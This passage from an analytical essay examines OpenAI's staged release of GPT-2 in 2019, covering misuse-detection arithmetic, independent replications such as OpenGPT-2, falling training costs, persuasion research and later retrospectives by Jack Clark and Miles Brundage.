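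A simple model can connect these lags to the length of a pause. Take a kind of misuse that will eventually come to light, and let *m* be the median number of weeks from release to discovery. Assume that a case still hidden at the start of any week has the same chance of coming to light during that week, however long it has already been hidden. This is called an exponential distribution. Half the cases are still hidden after *m* weeks, a quarter after 2*m* and an eighth after 3*m*, so the share discovered within *T* weeks is

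1 − 2^(−*T*/*m*).

Each version of GPT-2 stayed public during the later pauses, so by the full release on 5 November 2019 the smallest had been available for nearly 38 weeks and the 774-million-parameter version for only 11. The table gives the share of each version's misuse that would have been discovered by then.

| Version | Weeks public before the full release | *m* = 4 | *m* = 13 | *m* = 26 | *m* = 52 |
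|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 37.7 | Over 99% | 87% | 63% | 40% |
| 355 million | 26.6 | 99% | 76% | 51% | 30% |
| 774 million | 11.0 | 85% | 44% | 25% | 14% |

If people typically discover misuse within a month, even the shortest pause was long enough. If they typically need a year, OpenAI would have missed about six in seven cases of misuse of the 774-million-parameter version. Misuse of that version mattered most to the decision about releasing the full model because it was the most similar to it, but OpenAI had the longest record for the version that people had least reason to misuse.

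The exponential assumption probably overstates how well the pauses caught slow harms. It makes discoveries most frequent immediately after release, when in reality people are still building tools and looking for uses. If the delay instead has two exponential parts of equal average length, one before the misuse and one before its discovery, an 11-week pause catches 5% of cases instead of 14% when the median total delay is 52 weeks. With a median of 26 weeks, it catches 16% instead of 25%.

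One clear case of misuse might have been enough to make OpenAI stop the release. If ten people independently misused the 774-million-parameter version and the median lag was 52 weeks, the exponential model gives a 77% chance that at least one of them would be discovered within 11 weeks. A pause is therefore much more likely to reveal widespread misuse than a single serious operation.

The first reported case of a given kind of misuse is the one that came to light soonest, perhaps out of dozens, and typical cases take longer. The 45 weeks for fake Facebook accounts would therefore be too low an estimate of *m* for that kind of campaign, even before allowing for campaigns that nobody has found.

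Some misuse is never discovered, which lowers these detection probabilities further. If only half of cases are ever discovered, the 14% falls to 7%. When the probability is that low, finding no misuse is very weak evidence that none occurred.

The same arithmetic applies to Lambert's first judgement on GLM-5.3. If the median time to discovery were 13 weeks, shorter than in most of the dated cases, about 23% of misuse would have been discovered in the first five weeks.

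### Which harms the pauses could have revealed

The pauses were long enough to reveal abusive posts, one of the harms OpenAI had listed in February 2019, by people who acted quickly and in public, as users of Stable Diffusion later did. OpenAI was also reading the sort of forums where such people boast. It found no wave of automated abuse, which is fairly good evidence that there wasn't one, although judging by GPT-4chan, misuse by one person with an unusual idea may take a year to appear.

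Impersonation is a borderline case. The Katie Jones profile reached the newspapers about 18 weeks after StyleGAN's release, which is longer than any single pause but well within the nine months of the whole release. A similar case involving the smallest GPT-2 could have come out before November 2019, though one involving the 774-million-parameter version probably could not.

The pauses were too short to reveal fraud and organised propaganda. Facebook first announced a large network that used fake faces after 45 weeks, the government-linked cases appeared after about a year and a half, and WormGPT appeared after around two years. Spam may start sooner, but investigators seldom trace it to a model. Fraud, propaganda and spam made up most of what OpenAI had said it feared.

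Longer pauses would have helped only up to a point. Under the exponential model, a developer that wants to catch 80% of cases has to wait about 2.3 times the median lag. With a median of 52 weeks, each pause would last more than two years, and GPT-2 had three. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, wrote in 2023 that serious research between stages takes weeks, months and sometimes years, but that waiting for long-term evidence of consequences is not feasible for powerful systems. GPT-2 would have been out of date before the second stage ended, because OpenAI was already offering GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, by June 2020.

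## What other developers did during the pauses

OpenAI's pauses could keep a capability from the public only until someone else published an equivalent model. The effective delay therefore runs from the day a developer announces that it is withholding a model to the first release of that model or a comparable one. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for 264 days, from 14 February to 5 November 2019, but the effective delay was probably about ten weeks shorter because two students published a model of the same size in late August.

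Solaiman and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to compare the potential for misuse of two language models with different strengths, especially once people fine-tuned them. They suggested asking how much time and expertise someone needs to produce a given amount of text of a given quality, with and without the model. Few people measured this in 2019, and most compared parameter counts instead, which can be misleading.

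### Replicas that stayed private

In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken since February with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had yet published a version with 1.5 billion parameters. The conversations were awkward because they touched on proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going, so it had to decide how long to pause without knowing how soon another group might publish a comparable model.

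When several groups have a replica, the delay depends on the group most willing to publish. Suppose five groups have one and each has a 10% chance of publishing it during a given pause. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 67%. A developer can reduce this risk only by persuading the other groups to wait.

Developers who replicate a withheld model and keep it private avoid the delay, though the public still has to wait. An intelligence agency that wanted GPT-2 could have trained its own. OpenAI accepted this, and Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources.

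### Connor Leahy changes his mind

One of the replicators was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. The computing would have been expensive, but Google lent him its AI chips free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme. He had never used those chips or built a model of GPT-2's type before. He trained his version for about a week on a machine that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

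He published his code, some samples and two smaller models. One was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version, which made it the largest GPT-2 model anyone could download at the time. He announced that he would publish the 1.5-billion-parameter version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Discussions with other researchers convinced him to keep the weights private. His main argument, in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, was about precedent. He thought someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed shared habits of caution before then. In his *Addendum*, he wrote that someone might use his weights as a shortcut to a better model, and that releasing them would "undermine my overall message" however weak they were.

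Leahy's model turned out to be very weak. OpenAI helped him compare it with GPT-2 by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and Leahy's model scored 43.79. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. Leahy had greatly overestimated his model because of measurement mistakes, such as letting test text mix with training text. He now doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2.

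If Leahy had published his replication on schedule, the full GPT-2 would have seemed to be available after 137 days, though nothing comparable was. OpenAI's paper left out details of the training, so Leahy had to guess at some of them, and his guesses seem to have made his model much worse. Withholding the training code therefore delayed a comparable model, though perhaps not by much, since Leahy believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix.

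### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, worked with colleagues on a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, which they announced in *OpenGPT-2*, and published the weights. Their post mentions OpenAI's release of 20 August, and a news article of 29 August quotes Cohen as the maker of an open version of GPT-2, so they must have published between those dates.

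They avoided much of Leahy's guesswork by starting from the code for Grover, the fake-news model from the University of Washington. They changed the training objective but kept most of Grover's settings. For training text they collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, much as OpenAI had, and removed near-duplicates, very short pages and anything not in English. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing, as it had for Leahy.

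Gokaslan and colleagues reported that OpenGPT-2's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. This is reasonable evidence that the two models were comparable, although nobody asked readers to rate OpenGPT-2's stories as the Cornell team had done for OpenAI's versions. If OpenGPT-2 was a fair substitute, the public waited between 187 and 196 days for the equivalent of the full GPT-2. The last pause officially lasted 77 days but kept a model of that size from the public for nine days at most.

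The students argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, and that they had shown it was not, because if two beginners could do it, so could many others. They also thought large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

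Their first argument is convincing for governments and companies, but much less so for the forum users OpenAI was watching. Few of those users could have obtained $50,000 of computing or would have spent months on the project, so for them it mattered a great deal whether somebody put finished weights online. Several groups had a replica by August but kept it private. Gokaslan and Cohen helped make one available to anyone.

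Their argument about detection was weaker because OpenAI's RoBERTa detector worked well, but a public full-size model did let defenders generate their own samples.

Gokaslan and his colleagues at Brown tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with questions about the model but failed, even though OpenAI was struggling to learn about replications at the time. Leahy had been in contact with OpenAI and held his model back. The Brown students disagreed with OpenAI on principle and might have published anyway, but a reply would have given OpenAI a chance to make its case.

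### Those who followed OpenAI's example

Other developers also held models back. In May 2019, Hugging Face, a language software company, released a chatbot based on GPT-2 and explained its limitations, but kept its larger model private. That summer, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, HAIM, noting that this matched the versions of GPT-2 and Grover that were already public.

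The Grover team published its code and smaller models, and gave the largest model to researchers who applied. More than 30 teams had received it by the time Rowan Zellers defended the policy in The Gradient. He wanted the restriction on the largest model to end eventually, for several reasons including the model's use as a detector.

He thought the danger was limited for now. Long articles give a model many chances to make a mistake, and propaganda has to stay on message, so directing Grover would take a lot of work. He also argued that security researchers need realistic attacks to study, and that a website for querying the model without downloading it would be either too open to stop misuse or too restrictive for good research.

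His team's survey gives some support to both sides of the first point. Zellers and colleagues had Grover rewrite articles from known propaganda sites, and asked people to rate the trustworthiness of the results on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rose from 2.19 for the human originals to 2.42 for Grover's versions, which is worrying. But Grover's articles matched their headlines less well, scoring 2.64 against 2.85, so a propagandist using it would have lost some control over the content.

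Zellers acknowledged problems with his application process. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and his team had made up the rules by itself, so the next group might choose quite different ones. He suggested that a paper's reviewers could vote on whether to release its model.

The restriction lasted only until 17 September 2019, when the team let anyone download the largest Grover. The team reasoned that releasing it would do little further harm, because several months had passed and other large models were now public.

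AI21 took the sizes already public as its guide, and the Grover team took other developers' releases as a reason to drop its own restriction. This reasoning is sensible for each developer, but it makes restraint fragile when everyone uses it, because each new release raised the size that the next developer could publish without appearing reckless. Developers also influenced each other through code. The Grover team withheld its largest weights but published the program that Gokaslan and Cohen used to build OpenGPT-2.

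### Larger models and the last pause

By the autumn, GPT-2 was no longer the largest language model, or even the largest that people could download.

| Model | Developer | Largest version, parameters | Status of that version in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy's replica | Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion | Never published |
| Nvidia's GPT-2-style model | Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Trained by August |
| OpenGPT-2 | Gokaslan and Cohen | 1.5 billion | Public in late August |
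| CTRL | Salesforce | 1.6 billion | Public in September |
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | 1.5 billion | Public from 17 September |
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | Public in October |

Nvidia's model was more than five times the size of GPT-2, but training it did not make it publicly available. T5 was larger still, but Google designed it mainly for tasks such as translating, summarising and answering questions, so it was not an obvious replacement for GPT-2 in continuing a news story.

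Salesforce's CTRL was a closer rival. Its users could add a label, called a control code, to request a particular kind of text, such as a news story or a product review. Zellers thought GPT-2 and Grover were poor tools for propaganda because users lacked control over the text, so CTRL was arguably the most useful of the three to a propagandist. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Salesforce tried out a review process based on work at the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, and published an analysis of the social effects of such models. It released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2, without first publishing a series of smaller models.

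OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model, to give the field a complete test case of staged release. In August, its policy director, Jack Clark, had told MIT Technology Review that developers of far more powerful AI would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

It was reasonable to finish the research before releasing the full model. The October surveys at Cornell and the Middlebury report both arrived during the last pause, and an earlier release would have made them less useful as an example of evidence gathered before a decision. Waiting also did the public little harm, since people who wanted a model of that size could already get one.

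The last pause was a poor example of withholding. Similar models were available for most of it, so it could not show whether keeping a 1.5-billion-parameter model private prevents harm. OpenAI also wanted to complete its example of staged release, which gave it a motive unrelated to safety for publishing the full model.

Other developers made the pause more informative in a way OpenAI had not planned. Anyone could use OpenGPT-2 for at least 68 days before the full release, so misuse of full-size models could have begun before OpenAI published its own. OpenAI's null finding on misuse covered language models in general, so it was slightly more relevant to the November decision than a search covering only the 774-million-parameter version would have been. But OpenGPT-2 had far fewer users than GPT-2, and the limits on OpenAI's monitoring also applied to it.

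Outsiders disagreed about the value of GPT-2's staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had not been very useful in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### The falling cost of a replica

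Reproducing GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Andrej Karpathy has published several programs that do it, and the table gives his figures for the computing costs. Each run from 2024 onwards used one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

| Date | Result | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | 168 hours | about $43,000 |
| July 2024 | Model of the same size | 24 hours | $672 |
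| October 2025 | Model slightly better than GPT-2 | 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | Model matching GPT-2's test score | 3 hours | about $73 |
| March 2026 | Model matching GPT-2's test score | 2 hours | about $48 |

The first and fourth rows come from a note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) reposted. His 2019 figure assumes 32 Google chips at $8 an hour each. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) summarises the second run, and Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes the third. The last figure is from Karpathy's own *nanochat*, which adds that the price can fall to about $15 on spare machines that a cloud company may reclaim at short notice. Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024) describes a reproduction of only the smallest version of the model.

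Karpathy calculated that the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The comparison slightly favors the newer models. In 2024 he trained a model of GPT-2's full size, but the 2026 runs only had to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, which a model can do without writing equally convincing news stories. The prices also leave out failed attempts and people's time, which was most of what Leahy contributed.

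If the cost of a replica fell 2.5-fold a year, it would have roughly halved during the nine-month GPT-2 release. But Google was giving students free computing in 2019, so price did not determine the effective delay. Someone paying full price had to wait much longer, and Karpathy's reproduction for under $1,000 came almost five and a half years after OpenAI's announcement. If no developer had published weights for a model of that size, hobbyists might have waited years for one.

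The falling price matters mostly because more people now have to hold back for a pause to work. In 2019 only perhaps a few dozen groups with large grants or budgets had to, and OpenAI could at least try to talk to them. At $48, anyone with a credit card and some patience can make a model of GPT-2's ability, so no developer could now keep one from the public for more than a few days.

For a new model that costs $100 million to train, the same rate would bring the price down to $10 million in about two and a half years and to $1 million in five. That rate may not apply to such a model, because GPT-2 is small and programmers have competed to match its fixed level of performance as cheaply as possible. Even if it does, a rival that already has $100 million need not wait for the price to fall, and can end the pause by training and publishing its own version.

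## Whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold

Anyone has been able to download the full GPT-2 since November 2019, and nobody has yet documented serious harm from it. That doesn't prove OpenAI was wrong to withhold it in February 2019, because most of the evidence about whether it could do serious harm arrived later. Whether withholding it was reasonable depends on what OpenAI knew, or could have found out, at the time.

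### Persuasion and model size

OpenAI released GPT-2 from the smallest model to the largest because it assumed that bigger models were more dangerous. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of that assumption for propaganda in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 language models each write three short messages in favour of each of ten positions on American policy, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024 they recruited 25,982 American adults online. Most read one message and then reported how far they agreed with its position, while a control group answered without reading anything.

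Twenty-two of the models were open-weight and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, a range that includes all four sizes of GPT-2. The other two were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose sizes are secret. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each and got similar results when they assumed more.

A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards its position. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's size added 1.26 points. That is about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase and 0.9 for every doubling, whether from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters or from 100 billion to 200 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

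We would learn very little from putting GPT-2's sizes into this formula. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test GPT-2, and before testing the open-weight models, they fine-tuned each one on 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. GPT-2 had no such training, so given a request for an argument about border policy, it might have written another request instead of an argument.

A log-logistic curve fit somewhat better than the formula. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, it is S-shaped, with little effect from the smallest models, a steep rise in the middle and a plateau at the top. Nobody knows where the four versions of GPT-2 would fall on such a curve. If they fell on the steep part, doubling the size could matter much more than the average of 0.9 points suggests. Diminishing returns among today's large models therefore do not prove that the differences between GPT-2 versions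 were unimportant.

The likely reason for the pattern is that larger models were better at the basic task. The researchers gave each message one point each for sound English, staying on the subject and arguing the assigned side. Models with an average score of 2 or less persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness rose sharply between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer made a significant difference. They warn that the score might only be correlated with the real cause, since they could not assign it at random. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), describes the smallest model's messages as incoherent and off-topic. Eight of the people who read them, about 2%, abandoned the survey.

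If larger models persuade mainly by making fewer blunders, a human editor can supply much of the same advantage by discarding the texts that contain them. This fits the Cornell surveys, in which hand-picked stories from the two largest versions of GPT-2 were about equally credible. The full model would have added little for a propagandist willing to read every text. It would probably have been more useful for posting thousands of unread texts, though these would have included a good deal of nonsense.

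Fine-tuning can matter more than size for how persuasive a model is. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that such training could make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

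This result is a problem for a release staged by size, because anyone with the weights of a small version can fine-tune it. But even the small models of 2025 could hold a conversation and follow instructions, which GPT-2 could not do reliably. Hackenburg's team also used instruction examples from GPT-4, so nobody could have used them to improve GPT-2 in 2019. Still, people who keep a model's weights can apply better training methods years later, which is a reason not to judge the model only by what users can do with it in its first months.

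### Propaganda written with GPT-3

GPT-3 is a closer relative of GPT-2, though far larger. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared its writing with real propaganda. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point and three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per subject, 18 in all.

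In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. They asked whether people agreed with the main claim of each original article, such as that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. People answered on four of the subjects without reading anything and on the other two after reading an article.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
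|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each subject, from the improved prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high. The researchers used the survey answers to pick the most persuasive articles, so some of those articles will have ranked highest partly by luck. A propagandist would have to choose articles before seeing any answers. The originals also set a fairly low standard, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. The survey measured agreement immediately after reading, and people may have changed their minds back within days.

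Even so, GPT-3 could write propaganda about as well as professional propagandists, with very little editing. It would help a propagandist mainly by lowering costs. Goldstein and colleagues point out that someone who saves time on writing can spend it on fake accounts and websites, and can repeat one message in many wordings.

The experiment does not show that GPT-2 could have done the same. GPT-2 could process only 1,024 word fragments at once, so three example articles would have left little room for a fourth. It was also much worse at keeping to a point. The Cornell researchers used only their three or four favourite GPT-2 stories out of 20, while Goldstein's team discarded only two of 18 GPT-3 articles. The comparison is loose because the Cornell team wanted the best stories and Goldstein's team wanted only usable ones, but the gap is large.

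Even GPT-3 struggled with some long pieces. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, tested whether it could write a full article from a headline in the style of a particular newspaper. Without human help, it was only modestly successful at matching the newspaper. Extreme headlines gave more consistent results than neutral ones. Since a much larger model needed help with this task, the full GPT-2 probably could not have produced a fake newspaper on its own.

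Short texts were easier to pass off as human. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and others in which 697 people in five countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 against 0.92 for human ones. The difference is small, but a spammer only needs the machine to do about as well as a person. In 2019, Weiss had already used the smallest version of GPT-2 to write comments that readers could not distinguish from human ones. So the most credible danger from GPT-2 was in short texts on a narrow subject, which the model OpenAI released on the first day could write.

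### What misusers actually did

OpenAI reached a similar view about length after offering hosted access to GPT-3. It at first focused on long texts and capped the length of GPT-3's output, because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. In its 2022 account of misuse, OpenAI reported that loosening the limits in a trial had made little difference to how often users broke its rules. It now thought that short posts might be the greater risk, because people could use them to amplify misleading content or draw attention to it.

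Later misuse of GPT-3 casts doubt on the choice of tests in 2019. The Cornell surveys, the most careful evidence OpenAI had about readers, all concerned news stories. The people OpenAI later caught misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including spam. OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse in February 2019, but it misjudged which misuses would be common.

The 2022 account also has gaps. OpenAI did not publish how many cases fell into each category, how many people each case reached or whether anyone was harmed. It also acknowledged that it could not easily measure its models' effects on society. People planning covert influence campaigns may be missing from the count, because they had good reason to avoid a service on which OpenAI could read their requests.

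Some propagandists did use later models. *Generative propaganda* examines DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign. The site adopted AI tools while covering Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they helped it publish more articles on a broader range of subjects. Hackenburg and colleagues note that by 2024, OpenAI had confirmed that several state actors had used its models in covert influence operations.

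The invasion began in February 2022, so DC Weekly's operators took up AI more than two years after the full GPT-2 became free to download. They could have used it to generate text earlier. Perhaps they did not think of it, or tried it and found it too much trouble. Either suggests that the model was not very useful to them. Other groups may have used it secretly, though probably not on a large scale.

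Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That judgement was about models far stronger than GPT-2.

Defences had barely improved between February 2019 and the full release of GPT-2 that November, but no wave of misuse followed. An immediate release in February would therefore very likely have been uneventful too. The evidence is also good enough to reject the claim that the full model would soon fill the internet with convincing propaganda. It can't show that GPT-2 was harmless, because small-scale misuse may have gone untraced.

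### Jack Clark's second thoughts

Jack Clark, who helped make the decision as OpenAI's policy director, reappraised it on 3 June 2024, after he had moved to the rival developer Anthropic. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, wrote that every misuse on the February 2019 list had happened, but mostly much later and with much better systems. He also said the consequences had been less significant than he and his colleagues expected, and that the most disruptive use had been cheap, low-grade content published to make money, which they had left off the list.

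Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by imagining an evil version of itself, with the same skill and resources. Few organisations have both, even among intelligence agencies. Most people misuse a technology only when it becomes very easy to use, and language models became that easy with products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2019 report had allowed for this, since it sorted potential misusers by skill and covered the risk of a simple program that anyone could run. Clark's criticism applies better to the February announcement, which came before that analysis.

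Clark also admitted that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each of its warnings. It had named online impersonation as a danger without testing whether GPT-2 could do it. He considered the study of fake news articles a better example because it gave people a fact to argue about. The lack of testing is a strong point against OpenAI, which could have run a survey like Cornell's small first one before the announcement.

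Two of his other arguments are weaker. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had provoked people into building rivals such as OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL, and that a normal release would have led to fewer. This is plausible for OpenGPT-2, because its makers wanted to show that replication was easy. But Grover's developers wanted to study defences against fake news, and Salesforce wanted a model that users could steer, so both groups might well have built their models anyway.

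He also calculated that a model costing perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 would cost about $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody could control a technology that became so cheap. That is a good argument against withholding GPT-2 permanently, but OpenAI wanted a delay of months, and the price of a replica fell much less over nine months.

Clark's broader lesson for policy was that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee its misuses but are bad at predicting when they will arrive and how severe they will be. He had become wary of proposals such as licences for AI developers, partly because governments rarely give up powers once they have them. He still fully supported a 2019 recommendation that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

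### OpenAI's new account and Miles Brundage's objection

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a different explanation for the decision in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It said it had once expected artificial general intelligence, its term for AI that can do most things people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise on weaker systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example. It had since come to expect gradual progress, in which a developer learns how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

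Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected in posts on X. Nolan (2025) quotes them in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he considered iterative deployment before the approach had that name. He also said that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

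The record mostly supports Brundage. The February 2019 announcement was about fake news, impersonation and spam, none of which requires a jump to AGI. Clark's recollection also supports him. Clark wrote that he and his colleagues saw in GPT-2 all the successors that somebody could build by scaling it up, because they had measured ability rising with size. People who expected a sudden jump would have had less reason to be alarmed by such a trend.

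OpenAI's version is partly true. Clark said in 2019 that developers of far more powerful AI would need examples to learn from, so the company was practising for something bigger. Brundage also makes the original plan sound tidier than it was, since OpenAI did not describe a staged release until May. Both sides had an interest in their version, because Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI in 2025 made its money by releasing models.

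Brundage was mainly concerned that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and the company keeps releasing unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this very dangerous for advanced systems. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from their predecessors. By that standard, GPT-2's four versions, each two or three times the size of the last, were better suited to learning by release than a large jump between generations would be.

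### Judging the decision without hindsight

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that GPT-2's harmlessness proves little about whether OpenAI was right to withhold it. In February 2019, critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full weights at once, although nobody knew what effect that would have. He wrote that the release turned out to have no effect, but that developers release gradually to test whether a model is harmless while they can still stop. He also thought that anyone unwilling to risk acting too early on a technology that improves exponentially will act too late.

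A little arithmetic supports him. Let *p* be the chance that an immediate release causes serious harm that a delay would prevent, *H* the size of that harm and *C* the cost of the delay, in the same units. On average, the delay is worthwhile if

*pH* > *C*.

If the probability of harm, *p*, is 5%, a delay makes sense when the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as the wait. But in 19 out of 20 such cases the release would have done no harm, and the people who delayed it will look foolish. A developer could always avoid looking foolish in this way only by limiting delays to cases where harm was nearly certain.

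Hindsight still provides some evidence. Suppose one person had put the risk from GPT-2 at 5% and another at 50%. The quiet outcome had a probability of 95% on the first view and 50% on the second, so it favours the first by almost two to one. The evidence builds up quickly over a series of warnings. Ten quiet outcomes in a row have a probability of about 60% if each risk is 5%, but only about 0.1% if each is 50%. OpenAI never gave a probability for its concerns, so nobody can say how badly the outcome reflects on its judgement.

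OpenAI could also end a delay at any time, but it couldn't undo a release. Because so little was known about *p* in February 2019, I think this was a good reason for a short wait. It was a much weaker reason to announce the danger as prominently as OpenAI did, and I think that alarm was premature because no one had yet tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's stories.

### What the delay and the alarm cost

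The delay most affected people who needed the full model, particularly academics who could not afford to train their own. Those working on detection at least had a close substitute from August, and anyone content to study a smaller model lost almost nothing, even at the start. Nobody added up these losses, so whether the delay held research back or did almost no harm remains a matter of opinion.

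The alarm may have done more lasting harm to the credibility of later warnings. Critics in 2019 already suspected a publicity stunt, and the uneventful outcome gave them an example to cite. Thickstun, in *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, cites GPT-2 as a reason to doubt a much more recent claim by OpenAI about a dangerous system. He argues that investors will take claims about a model's danger as evidence of its power.

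One sceptical essay can't show how much credibility OpenAI lost, or whether that loss led anyone to ignore a sound warning. It is reasonable to suspect a developer of warning about its own product to gain attention, since such warnings do attract it. But a false alarm about one model is poor evidence about another with different abilities, so readers who dismiss every warning because of GPT-2 are too quick to rule out danger.

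Outsiders can judge a warning more easily when it is based on something that has already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed in unexpected ways during limited internal use. The weights had never left OpenAI's servers, so the company was able to pause access, build new tests and monitoring from those failures, and then restore limited access.

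## Later weight releases that came in steps

After GPT-2, OpenAI again published larger versions of a model one after another, in 2021 and 2022, with CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. If staged release also requires the developer to use the pauses to collect evidence that could change what it does next, the common claim that no major developer repeated the GPT-2 release is nearly right.

Solaiman defines staged release as taking place over a predetermined time, so a developer could fix all its dates in advance, do excellent research between them and publish the next version whatever the research found. A stricter test asks three things about a release:

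- Did each step give people a more capable model than the one before?
- Did the developer gather evidence between the steps, either by watching how people used the earlier version or by testing the next one?
- Could that evidence have stopped the next step?

GPT-2 easily meets the first two criteria. Whether one believes the evidence could have stopped OpenAI depends on how much one trusts the company. In August 2019 it announced that misuse or a partner's finding might change its plan, but it never said how much misuse would be enough. Outsiders should ask for at least a public statement like that before the next step, because a developer that goes ahead can always claim afterwards that it would have stopped if the evidence had been worse.

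If the developer had already trained the next version when the pause began, it chose to wait. Otherwise, the pause may just be the time that training took.

### CLIP

CLIP takes an image and a caption and calculates how well they match, so a user can sort photographs by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a dog". OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with their captions.

The Decoder's *New CLIP model aims to make Stable Diffusion even better* reports that OpenAI released the larger versions of CLIP in stages until April 2022. In all, OpenAI published nine versions on five occasions.

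| Date | Versions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50; ViT-B/32 | 102 million; 151 million |
| March 2021 | RN101; RN50x4 | 120 million; 178 million |
| July 2021 | RN50x16; ViT-B/16 | 291 million; 150 million |
| January 2022 | RN50x64; ViT-L/14 | 623 million; 428 million |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14@336px | 428 million |

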